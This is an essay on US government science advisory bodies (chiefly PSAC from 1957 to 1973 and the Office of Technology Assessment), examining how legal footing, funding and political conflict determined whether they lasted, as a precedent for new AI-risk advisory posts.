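# Scientists in US government posts as precedents for AI risk experts

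## Kinds of science advice post, and what it means for one to last

Governments appoint scientists to advise them on questions that politicians and ordinary officials cannot easily judge, such as whether a missile defence would work or how quickly the climate will warm. Since 2023 several governments have given such posts to people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and some observers take this as a sign that these people now have influence. A post shows lasting influence only if something of it remains after the government that created it leaves office.

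The AI posts are too recent to settle this, but the United States has a much longer record with scientists in other fields. An *advisory appointment* here means a government post that someone holds because of their scientific or technical knowledge. The holder advises or runs an expert office but has no power to decide policy. The adviser's *principal* is the person or institution the adviser serves and depends on, such as a president, a legislature or a minister. Most of the evidence comes from three American cases, each with a different principal or a different kind of job.

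The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973. According to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, its eighteen outside scientists and engineers met in Washington for two days a month, and the president's full-time science adviser chaired the meetings.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served Congress, which authorised it in 1972 and closed it in 1995. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

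Federal climate scientists are an ongoing case. They work for permanent agencies whose heads answer to the president, and a 1990 statute requires the government to publish the National Climate Assessment, a periodic report on climate change and its effects.

### Four kinds of legal footing

How easily a government can get rid of its advisers depends a good deal on the legal basis for their posts. That basis can be an executive decision, a statute, a yearly appropriation or civil-service employment.

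A post created by executive decision is the easiest to undo. A president signs an order, or the head of a department (in other countries, a minister) sets up an office, and a successor can reverse it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), presidents are generally free to amend, repeal or replace any earlier executive order. New presidents do this quickly. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within six weeks of taking office.

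Many offices inside departments are no more secure, because they were created by a department head rather than by Congress. Department heads often do this under a general "housekeeping" law that lets them distribute the department's business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). In 1977, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare set up the Office of Human Development Services on this basis. A later head can use the same discretion to merge such an office into another or close it, unless a statute or spending condition prevents it.

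A statute is much harder to undo because undoing it takes another statute, which needs either a majority in both houses and the president's signature or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. In January 1973 Richard Nixon sent Congress a budget with no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had created, and the agency's head told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal district court stopped this, holding that the plan to terminate the office was unlawful without new legislation. The Congressional Research Service describes the case law on this point as limited, though the principle is better established than the few rulings suggest.

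From 1932 to 1984, Congress periodically let presidents submit plans to move, merge and sometimes abolish agencies. Under most versions of the law, a plan took effect unless one or both houses voted it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) reports that presidents submitted more than 100 such plans. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress then changed the law to require its approval for each plan, and let the power lapse at the end of 1984. In February 2025, members of both houses introduced bills to revive it.

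Still, a statute gives an office only limited protection. Congress often assigns a task to the head of a department without specifying which office should do it, and the head can then give the task to someone else. The president also appoints the people who run the agency. An office can therefore still exist in law but have little to do.

A body also needs money to last. A statute normally stays in force until Congress repeals it, but an appropriation typically covers a single fiscal year, from October 1 to September 30, and then expires (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). (Congress sometimes grants money for longer, and it passes stopgap measures when the regular bills are late.) A body's supporters therefore have to secure its funding every year, while its opponents need to block it only once. Opponents don't have to repeal the body's statute either. Congress closed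 OTA by ending its funding and left its founding statute in place. Opponents wait at most about a year for a chance to do this, unless the body holds money that Congress granted for longer.

On paper, only Congress can cut off funds in this way, since the executive generally may not spend less than Congress has appropriated, but that rule is now in dispute. The Impoundment Control Act allows a president to withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. The president must then release whatever Congress has not agreed to cancel. But if the request arrives with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year, the money can expire before the president has to release it, which is called a "pocket rescission". Donald Trump used one in 2025 to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, giving heavy weight to the president's authority over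 foreign affairs.

In September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left, Trump tried this manoeuvre on domestic spending (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved by Congress*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, called the move illegal. *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (Roll Call, 2026) puts the sum at $810 million. That is small by federal standards, but expert offices also have small budgets. If the courts allow the manoeuvre for domestic programmes, a president could, without a vote in Congress, cancel any money such an office had not yet committed by late September.

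Unlike the other arrangements, which protect an office, civil-service law protects the person who holds it. Most career employees who have served a qualifying period can lose their jobs only for misconduct or poor performance. They have a right to notice and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that works somewhat like a court. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) sets out these rights and notes that people in posts of a "confidential" or policy-making character lack them. That group probably includes most advisers whom a president or cabinet secretary brings in personally. These advisers can lose their jobs as soon as that official leaves, or earlier.

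Each recent president has changed which federal posts are protected from dismissal. In October 2020 Trump created a new category, then called Schedule F, for career staff who influence policy. Joe Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it on his first day back in office in January 2025. On June 3, 2026, the White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* moved posts into the category, by then renamed Schedule Policy/Career, and gave agencies seven days to notify the people who held them. The order covered nearly 8,000 posts, about 97% of them at GS-15 (the top grade of the general federal pay scale) or higher, according to Bogardus (2026), in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. Agencies can now dismiss these employees more or less at will.

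The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the posts remain career posts and that removals will not take political affiliation into account. Unions have sued. The Federation of American Scientists objected when the government first proposed the rule, and its guide, *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM’s New Schedule Policy/Career*, repeats the concern that losing protection could expose specialised scientific and technical staff to political pressure. The concern has some basis in the wording, because the government's reading of "policy-making" work includes "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" draft regulations, as the Congressional Research Service notes. That covers a scientist who checks the technical section of a draft rule. However, 8,000 posts is far below the 50,000 that the government's personnel office once estimated it could move, though the president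 can add more.

Most advisory posts depend on two or three of these supports, and the weakest tends to determine whether the post lasts. Even a career scientist with full job protection, in an office that Congress created by statute, stops work if the office's appropriation ends.

Committees of outside experts come under a further law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). Roughly 1,000 federal advisory committees operate at any time, and many must hold open meetings and give the public access to their records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2016). FACA also calls for a fair balance of viewpoints among the members. A committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter, which lapses after two years unless the government renews it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory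 Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). If a president's order created the committee, a president can end it earlier by rescinding the order. A committee with its own open-ended statute can exist indefinitely, but it still needs a current charter to do any business. In 1993 and again in 2019, a president ordered agencies to end a third of the committees they were free to close, but neither order could terminate a committee that a statute required.

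### Post, body, function and policy

Up to four things can last, each independently of the others: the *post* (the individual's job), the *body* (the organisation around it), the *function* (the task that the body performed), and the *policy* (whatever decision its advice led to).

Scholars of government have used a similar division since the 1970s. Krause, Yi and Feiock (2014), in *What Happens after Program Termination?*, summarise a scheme by the political scientist Peter deLeon, who separated the ending of functions, organisations, policies and programmes. He held that functions are the hardest to end completely and programmes the easiest. Krause, Yi and Feiock add that when an organisation closes and another takes over its task, the event may be more a succession than a real termination. The scheme leaves out the individual's job, an important omission here because observers of the AI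 posts are counting appointments of particular people.

Posts, bodies, policies and functions don't always end together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a president sets up a five-member Dam Safety Panel by executive order. The panel recommends that engineers inspect every large dam once every five years, and Congress writes the recommendation into law. The next president revokes the order, which immediately ends the panel and its five posts. The policy and the function continue, because the law still requires the inspections and an agency's own engineers can do them.

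In the reverse case, Congress creates the panel by statute and funds it every year, while the president adopts its inspection rule by executive order. The next president revokes the rule. The panel still meets and its five experts keep their posts, but nobody has to inspect a dam on the schedule they proposed. Anyone who judged influence by counting posts would call this second panel the success, even though the first panel changed how the country looks after its dams.

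### Political shifts, and advisers who fall out of favour

A *political shift* is a change in which party controls the principal. For a presidential adviser, this happens when the other party wins the White House. For an office that serves Congress, it happens when control of the House or the Senate passes to another party, and for a post that serves a minister, when the governing party changes.

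Advisers can also lose their posts without a change of party. The official they advise can turn against them, even if he appointed them himself, because they criticised a favourite project in public, say, or because he came to think of them as disloyal. PSAC survived the change of party when Nixon took office, but he abolished it four years later, in 1973, so party politics doesn't explain its end. A statute or a civil-service job helps against both dangers, at least for a while. Friends in both parties help when power changes hands, but may do little for an adviser whose own president has stopped listening.

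The opposite mistake is to read too much into an appointment while it lasts. Advisers by definition do not make the decisions, and officials have many reasons to appoint experts besides wanting to follow their advice. For advisory committees, the Congressional Research Service's list of reasons includes reducing the workload of officials and members of Congress and giving experts a place to discuss a controversial subject "outside the political arena". A president can also appoint a committee to quiet a dispute for a year, then ignore its report.

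Even when policy matches the advice, the adviser may not have caused it. Principals tend to pick advisers whose views they already like, so they might have made the same decision with someone else in the post, or with no one. Better evidence would be a case in which the principal leaned one way, the adviser argued for the other, and the decision shifted toward the adviser's view. Such cases are harder to find than appointments, which governments announce in press releases.

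## Advisers who depend on one president's confidence: PSAC, 1957 to 1973

PSAC existed only by presidential decision, yet it lasted fifteen years under four presidents. It grew out of a committee of science advisers that Harry Truman's government set up in 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, an agency that planned wartime production. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who worked on PSAC's panels throughout its existence, writes in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that the earlier committee was still obscure when it met Dwight Eisenhower in March 1954.

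Hydrogen bombs had made Eisenhower anxious about a surprise attack, and the meeting led to a special panel of 42 men under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its intelligence group proposed the U-2 spy plane and the first satellites that sent photographic film back to earth. So Eisenhower already had reason to trust these people when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. About a month later he moved the committee into the White House as PSAC, with Killian as its chairman and his own full-time science adviser. The move is described in *Advising or Legitimizing?*, part of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. (Both authors were physicists who wanted scientists to speak out more, which colours their account.)

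### How the committee worked

According to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, presidents appointed PSAC's eighteen members to staggered four-year terms. Four or five seats would therefore come open in a typical year, so a new president inherited most of the committee and could replace it only gradually, unless he abolished it. In *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Guyford Stever (2002) recalls that the early members came from a small circle of physical scientists who knew each other from the Second World War, many of them from the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos or the radar laboratory at MIT. Stever, who was also from MIT, took over much of the science advisory role that Nixon abolished in 1973.

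Panels did most of PSAC's detailed work. About a dozen existed at any time, each with ten to fifteen members, and usually only one or two of these sat on PSAC itself. All PSAC members had high-level security clearances, and many of the reports were secret. Each year, before the budget decisions, the Strategic Military Panel sent the president a Top Secret memo on whatever missile defence the Army was proposing. The memo described how well the system would perform and how an enemy could defeat it, for example by sending more warheads than it could handle.

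That sort of answer was typical. PSAC's members were as ready to tell a president what technology could not do as what it could, according to the publisher's summary of Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow*, a history of the committee. Wang gives the example of a project to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which cost about $1 billion and which he calls impractical. A president had few other ways to check such a project, because most of the technical advice came from the departments that wanted to build it. PSAC's main job was to give the White House a second opinion.

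Congressional committees also could not question the adviser, because his advice to the president was confidential. In 1962 John F. Kennedy's adviser, Jerome Wiesner, needed more staff, and the money had to come from Congress. Kennedy sent Congress a reorganisation plan that created the Office of Science and Technology (OST), with a director whom committees could summon. The adviser now also served as OST director, so committees could question him in that role but not about his confidential advice to the president. Stever calls the structure "chimerical", though he thinks it worked.

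The plan transferred the task of evaluating other agencies' research programmes away from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, which had held that task on paper. Kennedy argued in his message to Congress that the NSF could not do this satisfactorily because it stood at the same level as the agencies it had to judge.

### Six advisers in fifteen years

| Science adviser | President | Term |
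|---|---|---|
| James Killian | Eisenhower | 1957–1959 |
| George Kistiakowsky | Eisenhower | 1959–1961 |
| Jerome Wiesner | Kennedy | 1961–1964 |
| Donald Hornig | Johnson | 1964–1969 |
| Lee DuBridge | Nixon | 1969–1970 |
| Edward David | Nixon | 1970–1973 |

These are Stever's dates. The *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* ends Wiesner's term in 1963, and the American Institute of Physics reference page *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* starts David's in 1971. Neither difference changes the average much. The six advisers' terms spanned a little over fifteen years, from November 1957 to David's resignation on January 3, 1973, or about two and a half years each. Hornig served five of those years, and the other five men averaged about two.

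Each new president soon had a new adviser, and the post changed hands every two or three years, but the committee carried on and was fairly stable.

### Losing ground

PSAC's first decade was its best, and Stever traces the decline to changes that began under Kennedy. Under Eisenhower, the science adviser and PSAC had been almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, greatly enlarged the National Security Council staff, and defence questions moved there. The science adviser's agenda spread to the environment, food and eventually energy. Physicists could give Eisenhower a fairly definite answer on whether to use solid fuel in rockets, but how strict car emission standards should be depends much more on economics and politics, and their analyses of such questions tended to give arguments on both sides without a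 clear answer.

Garwin quotes an example of PSAC's loss of territory from a letter written for discussion in PSAC in December 1969. According to the letter, Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for Bundy, did not know that PSAC existed at a time when three of its panels were deeply involved in the war. He found out only after he had left for a research institute.

The war also damaged personal relations. Stever writes that Lyndon Johnson and his political staff began to lose confidence in the science advisers as it went on. Some people also complained that the committee put scientists' interests ahead of the president's. They saw it as a "science lobby" for money to universities, according to *White House Office of S&T Policy*, a background article reposted by CAMD, an Australasian association of museum directors. But Garwin remembers that PSAC did little to promote science funding,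 because members thought it would look like a conflict of interest, and would be one. Both accounts could be true, since people might see a committee made up largely of professors as a lobby even if it did little to seek funding.

### The antiballistic missile

Missile defence had occupied PSAC since its first months. Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy an antiballistic missile (ABM) system after their advisers told them the technology was inadequate. By 1967 Johnson was under heavy pressure to build one from the military chiefs, congressional committees and Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run against him. In a last attempt to stop it, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, invited every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon director of research to give Johnson their views in person. All of them argued against deployment except John Foster, who held the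 Pentagon job at the time, but Johnson went ahead with it.

In a September 1967 speech, McNamara announced a "light" system aimed at China and named seven of these scientists as opponents of a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union. He did not mention that six of them had also opposed the light system. *Advising or Legitimizing?* treats the speech as the end of an era. A few advisers, including Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe and Herbert York, then took the matter to Congress and the public.

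Their main platform was a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee. In March 1969, before the new Nixon administration had taken a public position, Killian, Kistiakowsky, Bethe and York all testified against Johnson's plan. They argued that even Chinese missiles could easily get through, and that the system was unnecessary and could start a new arms race. Opponents in the Senate increasingly relied on the first, technical argument because they hoped it would persuade colleagues who had no objection to an arms race as such.

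On March 14 Nixon announced Safeguard, which was basically Johnson's system with the missile sites moved away from cities. The senators then tried to find out which independent scientists had approved it. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, supplied eight names, and Gore invited four of them. One declined, writing that his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections, and one of them, Gordon MacDonald, endorsed only a very limited version.

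Laird's deputy, David Packard, did worse when J. William Fulbright, who chaired the full committee, pressed him for the names of outside scientists he had talked to. Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had led PSAC's strategic weapons panel. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the decision unwise. The Pentagon later disclosed in written answers that the administration had consulted PSAC three days after the announcement.

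Accounts differ on whether PSAC's members were free to say any of this in public. According to *Advising or Legitimizing?*, the members were almost unanimously against Safeguard, and the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. Garwin recalls that several members asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying. DuBridge put the question to Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress ought to have their personal views. The case of Kenneth Pitzer, who had chaired a PSAC panel on the dangers of underground nuclear tests, gives Garwin's account some support. According to a note in von Hippel and Primack (1972), an article on science advising in *Science*, Pitzer got DuBridge's permission to publish his personal views in 1969. The White House probably allowed members to speak for themselves but expected them to keep quiet about what the committee had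 advised. This distinction was hard to maintain in practice, because a senator listening to a PSAC member could guess what PSAC thought.

The subcommittee held another round of hearings in 1970. Foster, still in charge of Pentagon research, told the senators that an expert group had found the equipment would do the job the department wanted. Two members of that group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the group had taken no such position. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense from any direction. A month later the Pentagon released the group's report, in which the group said the country could design a more cost-effective defence for its missile bases.

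White House officials had lost patience with PSAC. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo about missile defence, "We must get PSAC out of strategy."

### The supersonic transport

Garwin himself clashed with the administration over a passenger aircraft, the supersonic transport (SST). In 1963 Kennedy had committed federal money to an SST that would outdo the Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, describes how the design departed from Kennedy's conditions. The aircraft was supposed to weigh 350,000 pounds, but the design grew to 750,000. Kennedy's proposal limited the sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, to 2 pounds per square foot while the aircraft accelerated, but the expected figure rose to 3.5.

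The government already knew how people reacted to much weaker sonic booms. In 1964 it had subjected Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of those polled did not think they could learn to live with the booms.

When Nixon took office in January 1969, he ordered two reviews. A committee of senior officials conducted one, and its panel on the environment concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the boom intolerable. Nixon asked DuBridge for the other, an independent assessment, and DuBridge assembled a panel of outside experts under Garwin. In its final report, dated March 30, 1969 in a list of Garwin's papers hosted by FAS, Garwin's panel recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. DuBridge had given the officials' committee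 similar advice that month. In September Nixon announced that the programme would continue, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

The administration withheld both reports. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced the release of the officials' report after about eight months, but could not get Garwin's. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical of the programme. That month Senator William Proxmire asked the members of the officials' committee whether they had changed their minds. All said no except DuBridge, who said he now shared the president's faith in American industry. "I am a soldier," he told another congressman. David replaced him in September and campaigned for the aircraft.

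Garwin testified before three congressional committees, which knew whom to invite because DuBridge had mentioned the panel in public. He drew on public sources and did not discuss his report. His best-known line was that an SST would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. (The SST was rated at 125 decibels, against a limit of 108 for ordinary jets, and a difference of 17 decibels is a factor of fifty in sound power.) He said he felt like "a lawyer who has many clients". He argued that as a part-time adviser he could help both Congress and the president, as long as he did not use what he had learned in confidence from one to serve the other.

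Few advisers behaved like this. Von Hippel and Primack found that most stayed silent even when they knew that officials were misleading the public. Some thought that they would achieve nothing by speaking out and would lose their influence inside the government. Others thought that an elected president was entitled to decide and that their duty ended once they had informed him. DuBridge's replies are a fairly pure example of this second view, which has some merit, because presidents will stop asking for candid advice if they expect advisers to repeat it in Senate hearings.

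Meanwhile Gary Soucie, the director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and another citizen sued for Garwin's report under the Freedom of Information Act. The district court dismissed the case, ruling that OST was merely part of the president's staff. The appeals court reversed this on April 13, 1971. *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (Bazelon, 1971) held that OST was an agency, because it independently evaluated federal programmes and Congress had expected to get information from it. The lower court now had to decide whether any exemption covered the report. So the 1962 plan that gave the science adviser more staff also opened his files to requests from outsiders. A concurring judge, Malcolm Wilkey, thought the suit unnecessary, since the panel's members could tell Congress what they thought of the aircraft. He saw nothing improper in this as long as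 they did not reveal exactly what they had advised the president.

The release of the report that August ended the lawsuit, according to *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971), a note in the environmental law journal ELR. Congress had already cancelled the aircraft.

### The end

In the autumn of 1972, PSAC's members met to discuss how the committee could improve its relations with the president, and learned at the meeting that they had been dismissed. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Stever, who had arrived late and met the members coming out.

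Nixon could end PSAC on his own authority, but OST had been created by a reorganisation plan in 1962, and abolishing it required another. On January 12, 1973, George Shultz, the treasury secretary, told Stever that the White House was abolishing OST and that many of its duties would go to the NSF, which Stever directed. At lunch the next day, Stever argued that the government still needed something like PSAC, but Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, said that it would not have one.

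The White House announced Reorganization Plan No. 1 on January 26. Congress had 60 days to veto the plan and did not. Stever had expected a fight and was close to shock. After he testified about the changes, one congressman remarked that the president could presumably organise his White House as he liked. The plan took effect on July 1.

The NSF took over OST's civilian tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017). National security work went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, and the budget office took over the review of agencies' research budgets. Few of OST's staff moved to the NSF. Many were bitter, and some saw the move as a step down. Stever became science adviser in addition to his existing job, at first reporting to the president through Shultz. After scientists complained, the White House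 said in July that he would have direct access to the president and would also handle secret defence questions. Killian was not convinced, and more than a year later he still described an adviser who reported to the treasury secretary and had no part in defence.

This largely restored the arrangement Kennedy had rejected in 1962, and the NSF was again expected to judge agencies of its own rank. The NSF's governing board was mostly pleased, and some members recalled that the board had been meant to play this role from the start.

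### Why Nixon closed it

The usual explanation is that Nixon punished the scientists for opposing him in public. Stever gives this as an immediate reason, and Garwin thinks the conflict over missile defence "probably contributed". Stever also remembers that PSAC's name was anathema in the White House by 1973, which fits Shultz and Ash's refusal to consider any replacement.

It is less clear why Nixon acted when he did. The worst of the public conflict came in 1969 and 1970, and he could have dissolved PSAC at any time after that. He may have waited until he was safely re-elected. But the January 1973 plan also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had a comparable public quarrel with him, so part of his motive may have been to make the White House smaller.

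Nixon was not hostile to PSAC at first. Kissinger asked for a PSAC panel on chemical and biological weapons. When the panel later asked how toxins should be treated, Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to cover them.

Stever thinks it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone. He says that by the time of the dissent, the committee had spent a decade losing subjects to advise on, access and supporters. I think this explains why Nixon *could* close PSAC better than why he wanted to. Eisenhower would have lost his best source of advice on missiles if he had closed it in 1958, but by 1973 Nixon got that advice elsewhere, and Congress hardly objected to the closure.

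The official reason was that OST had been so successful that the agencies now had enough expertise to coordinate their own research. William Baker, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave reporters this explanation, according to AIP's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*, a news report of March 1973. Baker chaired a group of scientists and engineers that had formed just before the election to support Nixon. The agencies did have far more scientists than in 1957, and a former PSAC member told the magazine that the new route through Shultz might even work better for civilian research. But PSAC existed to check what the agencies' own experts told the president, and that check was still needed when the agencies had more experts. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the SST project, had plenty of technical staff and stayed optimistic about the aircraft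 throughout.

PSAC had survived two changes of the president's party, in 1961 and 1969. Because members served four-year terms, nearly everyone on the committee Nixon dismissed must have started or renewed their term while he was president, so he was not removing another party's appointees.

### OSTP and PCAST

The White House soon saw the loss as at least a public relations problem. In August 1974, two weeks after Gerald Ford replaced Nixon, an official named Whitehead drew up a list of scientists for the new president to meet. In *Memorandum for Bill Baroody*, he wrote that relations with scientists had become "a bit strained since we did away with the Science Adviser" (Whitehead, 1974). He also wanted a broader group than the academic physicists who had dominated such contacts.

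The National Academy of Sciences was already pressing for a replacement. A committee under Killian proposed a White House council created by statute, with Senate-confirmed members and a staff of 25 or 30. In written answers to Congress, Killian called the NSF arrangement "inherently unsatisfactory". He said that Stever was fully occupied running the NSF, and that a president needed an adviser with no other loyalties. He also urged Ford to appoint one at once, without waiting for legislation.

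Ford agreed that science advising should return to the White House, and in 1976 Congress passed an act creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The science adviser's office now had its own statute, but a president could still leave it without a confirmed director, as Donald Trump did for nearly two years after he took office in 2017.

The 1976 act also provided for an outside committee, the President's Committee on Science and Technology, but Jimmy Carter abolished it through a reorganisation plan in 1977. Ronald Reagan had a White House Science Council, but PSAC had no real counterpart until 1990, when George H. W. Bush set up the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order.

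Every president since then has had a PCAST, but each has created his own, so the name and function have lasted much longer than any group of advisers. In his first term, Trump waited until October 2019 to create his council, while Joe Biden created his within a week of taking office in 2021. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order and set up a new council of up to 24 members, co-chaired by his science adviser and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency.

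PCAST also has a different place in government than PSAC had in its best years. Garwin thought Barack Obama's PCAST was unusually vigorous, but it met for two days six times a year, half as often as PSAC. Its members included senior people from Google and Microsoft, and its reports dealt more with civilian subjects than with weapons and space.

### Garwin after PSAC

Garwin's second term on PSAC ended when the committee did, but he continued to work as an adviser for another four decades. Even the Nixon administration had kept using him. He led a study of fighter aircraft for Laird and Packard, who had both defended Safeguard in the Senate. In the 1980s he sat on panels on nuclear missile basing and missile defence for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He later chaired the State Department's advisory board on arms control. George W. Bush's administration dismissed the board in 2001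 and later awarded Garwin the National Medal of Science.

Unlike most advisers, he drew his salary from IBM, so no president could end his career, and he knew more about certain weapons than almost anyone else alive. In 2012 he was an unpaid consultant to OSTP.

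## An agency that depends on a yearly appropriation: OTA, 1972 to 1995

PSAC worked for the president, and Congress had no equivalent. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees often had to judge a research programme on the testimony of the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. That year the House science committee set up a subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, to look for better advice.

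Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, finds two motives in what followed. Daddario worried about the side effects of new technology, especially on the environment, and wanted an office to warn Congress about them early. He called this "technology assessment". Many of his colleagues cared more about Congress holding its own against the executive, which was asking it to pay for missile defence and the SST. The second motive gradually took over, partly because the first alarmed industry. Critics called technology assessment "technology harassment", and Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of a technology, even with hindsight. He thought Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. Daddario answered that the office would supply information and not regulate anything.

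When the House debated the bill in February 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". H. R. Gross of Iowa called the proposed office "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) could not hire the few people needed. Opponents of OTA were still asking this in 1995.

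Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, made the most important change to the bill, which had given the office an eleven-member board with four members appointed by the president. Brooks argued that the president could also count on the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and that these six would pick a director to their liking, giving the president a majority of seven to four. The House replaced this board with one made up entirely of members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Most Democrats voted for it, and Republicans split almost evenly. Nixon signed it on October 13, 1972, three months before he announced the end of OST.

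### A board with equal numbers

In its final form, the act gave OTA a board of six senators and six representatives. Each party got three seats from each chamber, whichever party held the majority, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA could start a study only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member. Because ordinary members could not order studies, OTA was not overwhelmed with requests, but most of Congress had no dealings with it.

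The act also created an advisory council with ten outside members, but the board did not intend to share control. Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted OTA's first study to be on generic drugs, to settle an argument before his health subcommittee. The council was not due to meet for another month, so the board approved the study without it. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

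That first study made recommendations, but Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, said in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that all later assessments set out options and their likely consequences instead. Some members found this unhelpful, and one leading congressman complained to the New York Times that Congress needed "clear strategic advice". But a recommendation on a disputed subject would have annoyed half the board.

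Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* builds a theory on this sort of pressure, linking experts' political behavior to the structure of the institution they serve. A president is a single principal who wants help getting his way, whereas OTA had many principals who disagreed with each other, and it could keep the support of them all only by staying neutral.

### One study, from request to delivery

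In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA to examine how people used polygraph (lie detector) tests, what scientists disputed about them, and what affected their accuracy.

*Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's history of the agency in The New Atlantis, describes the usual route for such requests. The committee's chair made the request, and OTA required the senior minority member to agree. The staff usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject, so that no powerful chair would feel ambushed. The board then had to approve the study. A small team of OTA employees did most of the research and writing, with help from contractors. The team heard from an advisory panel that included people with a stake in the outcome, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. OTA consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year across all its projects.

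For the polygraph study, the team assessed the existing scientific literature rather than running its own experiments. It found no scientific support for using the test to screen employees. In criminal investigations, the test detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant". In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs.

Few members of Congress would read a full OTA report, so the agency usually also produced a separate summary and a one-page version for members, and offered a briefing to anyone who wanted one.

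A full assessment usually took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. From 1985 Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143, though in some years contractors raised the actual headcount well above that. The budget grew from $2 million in the first year to about $22 million in the last, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. OTA produced about 750 publications, or some 35 a year, but only a few hundred were book-length assessments.

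### Early trouble, and the Republican Senate of 1981

Party politics affected OTA at first, despite its balanced board. Several board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In May 1977, soon after Kennedy became chairman for a second time, Daddario abruptly resigned as director. A Republican quit the board a week later, saying that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Newspapers reported that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to make room for an aide, which both men denied.

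The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, insisted on the power to hire and fire. When a senator threatened to halve the budget if he removed the aides, Peterson said he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. He won that fight but soon lost one over a list of long-range topics, which he had drawn up with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The committee chairs on the board thought the list would crowd out their own requests, and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, was furious that it included population growth and mentioned contraception. Peterson left in early 1979.

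Many insiders thought his successor, the physicist John Gibbons, was OTA's last chance, according to Kunkle. Gibbons surveyed the committees every year about what they needed and steered the office away from advocacy.

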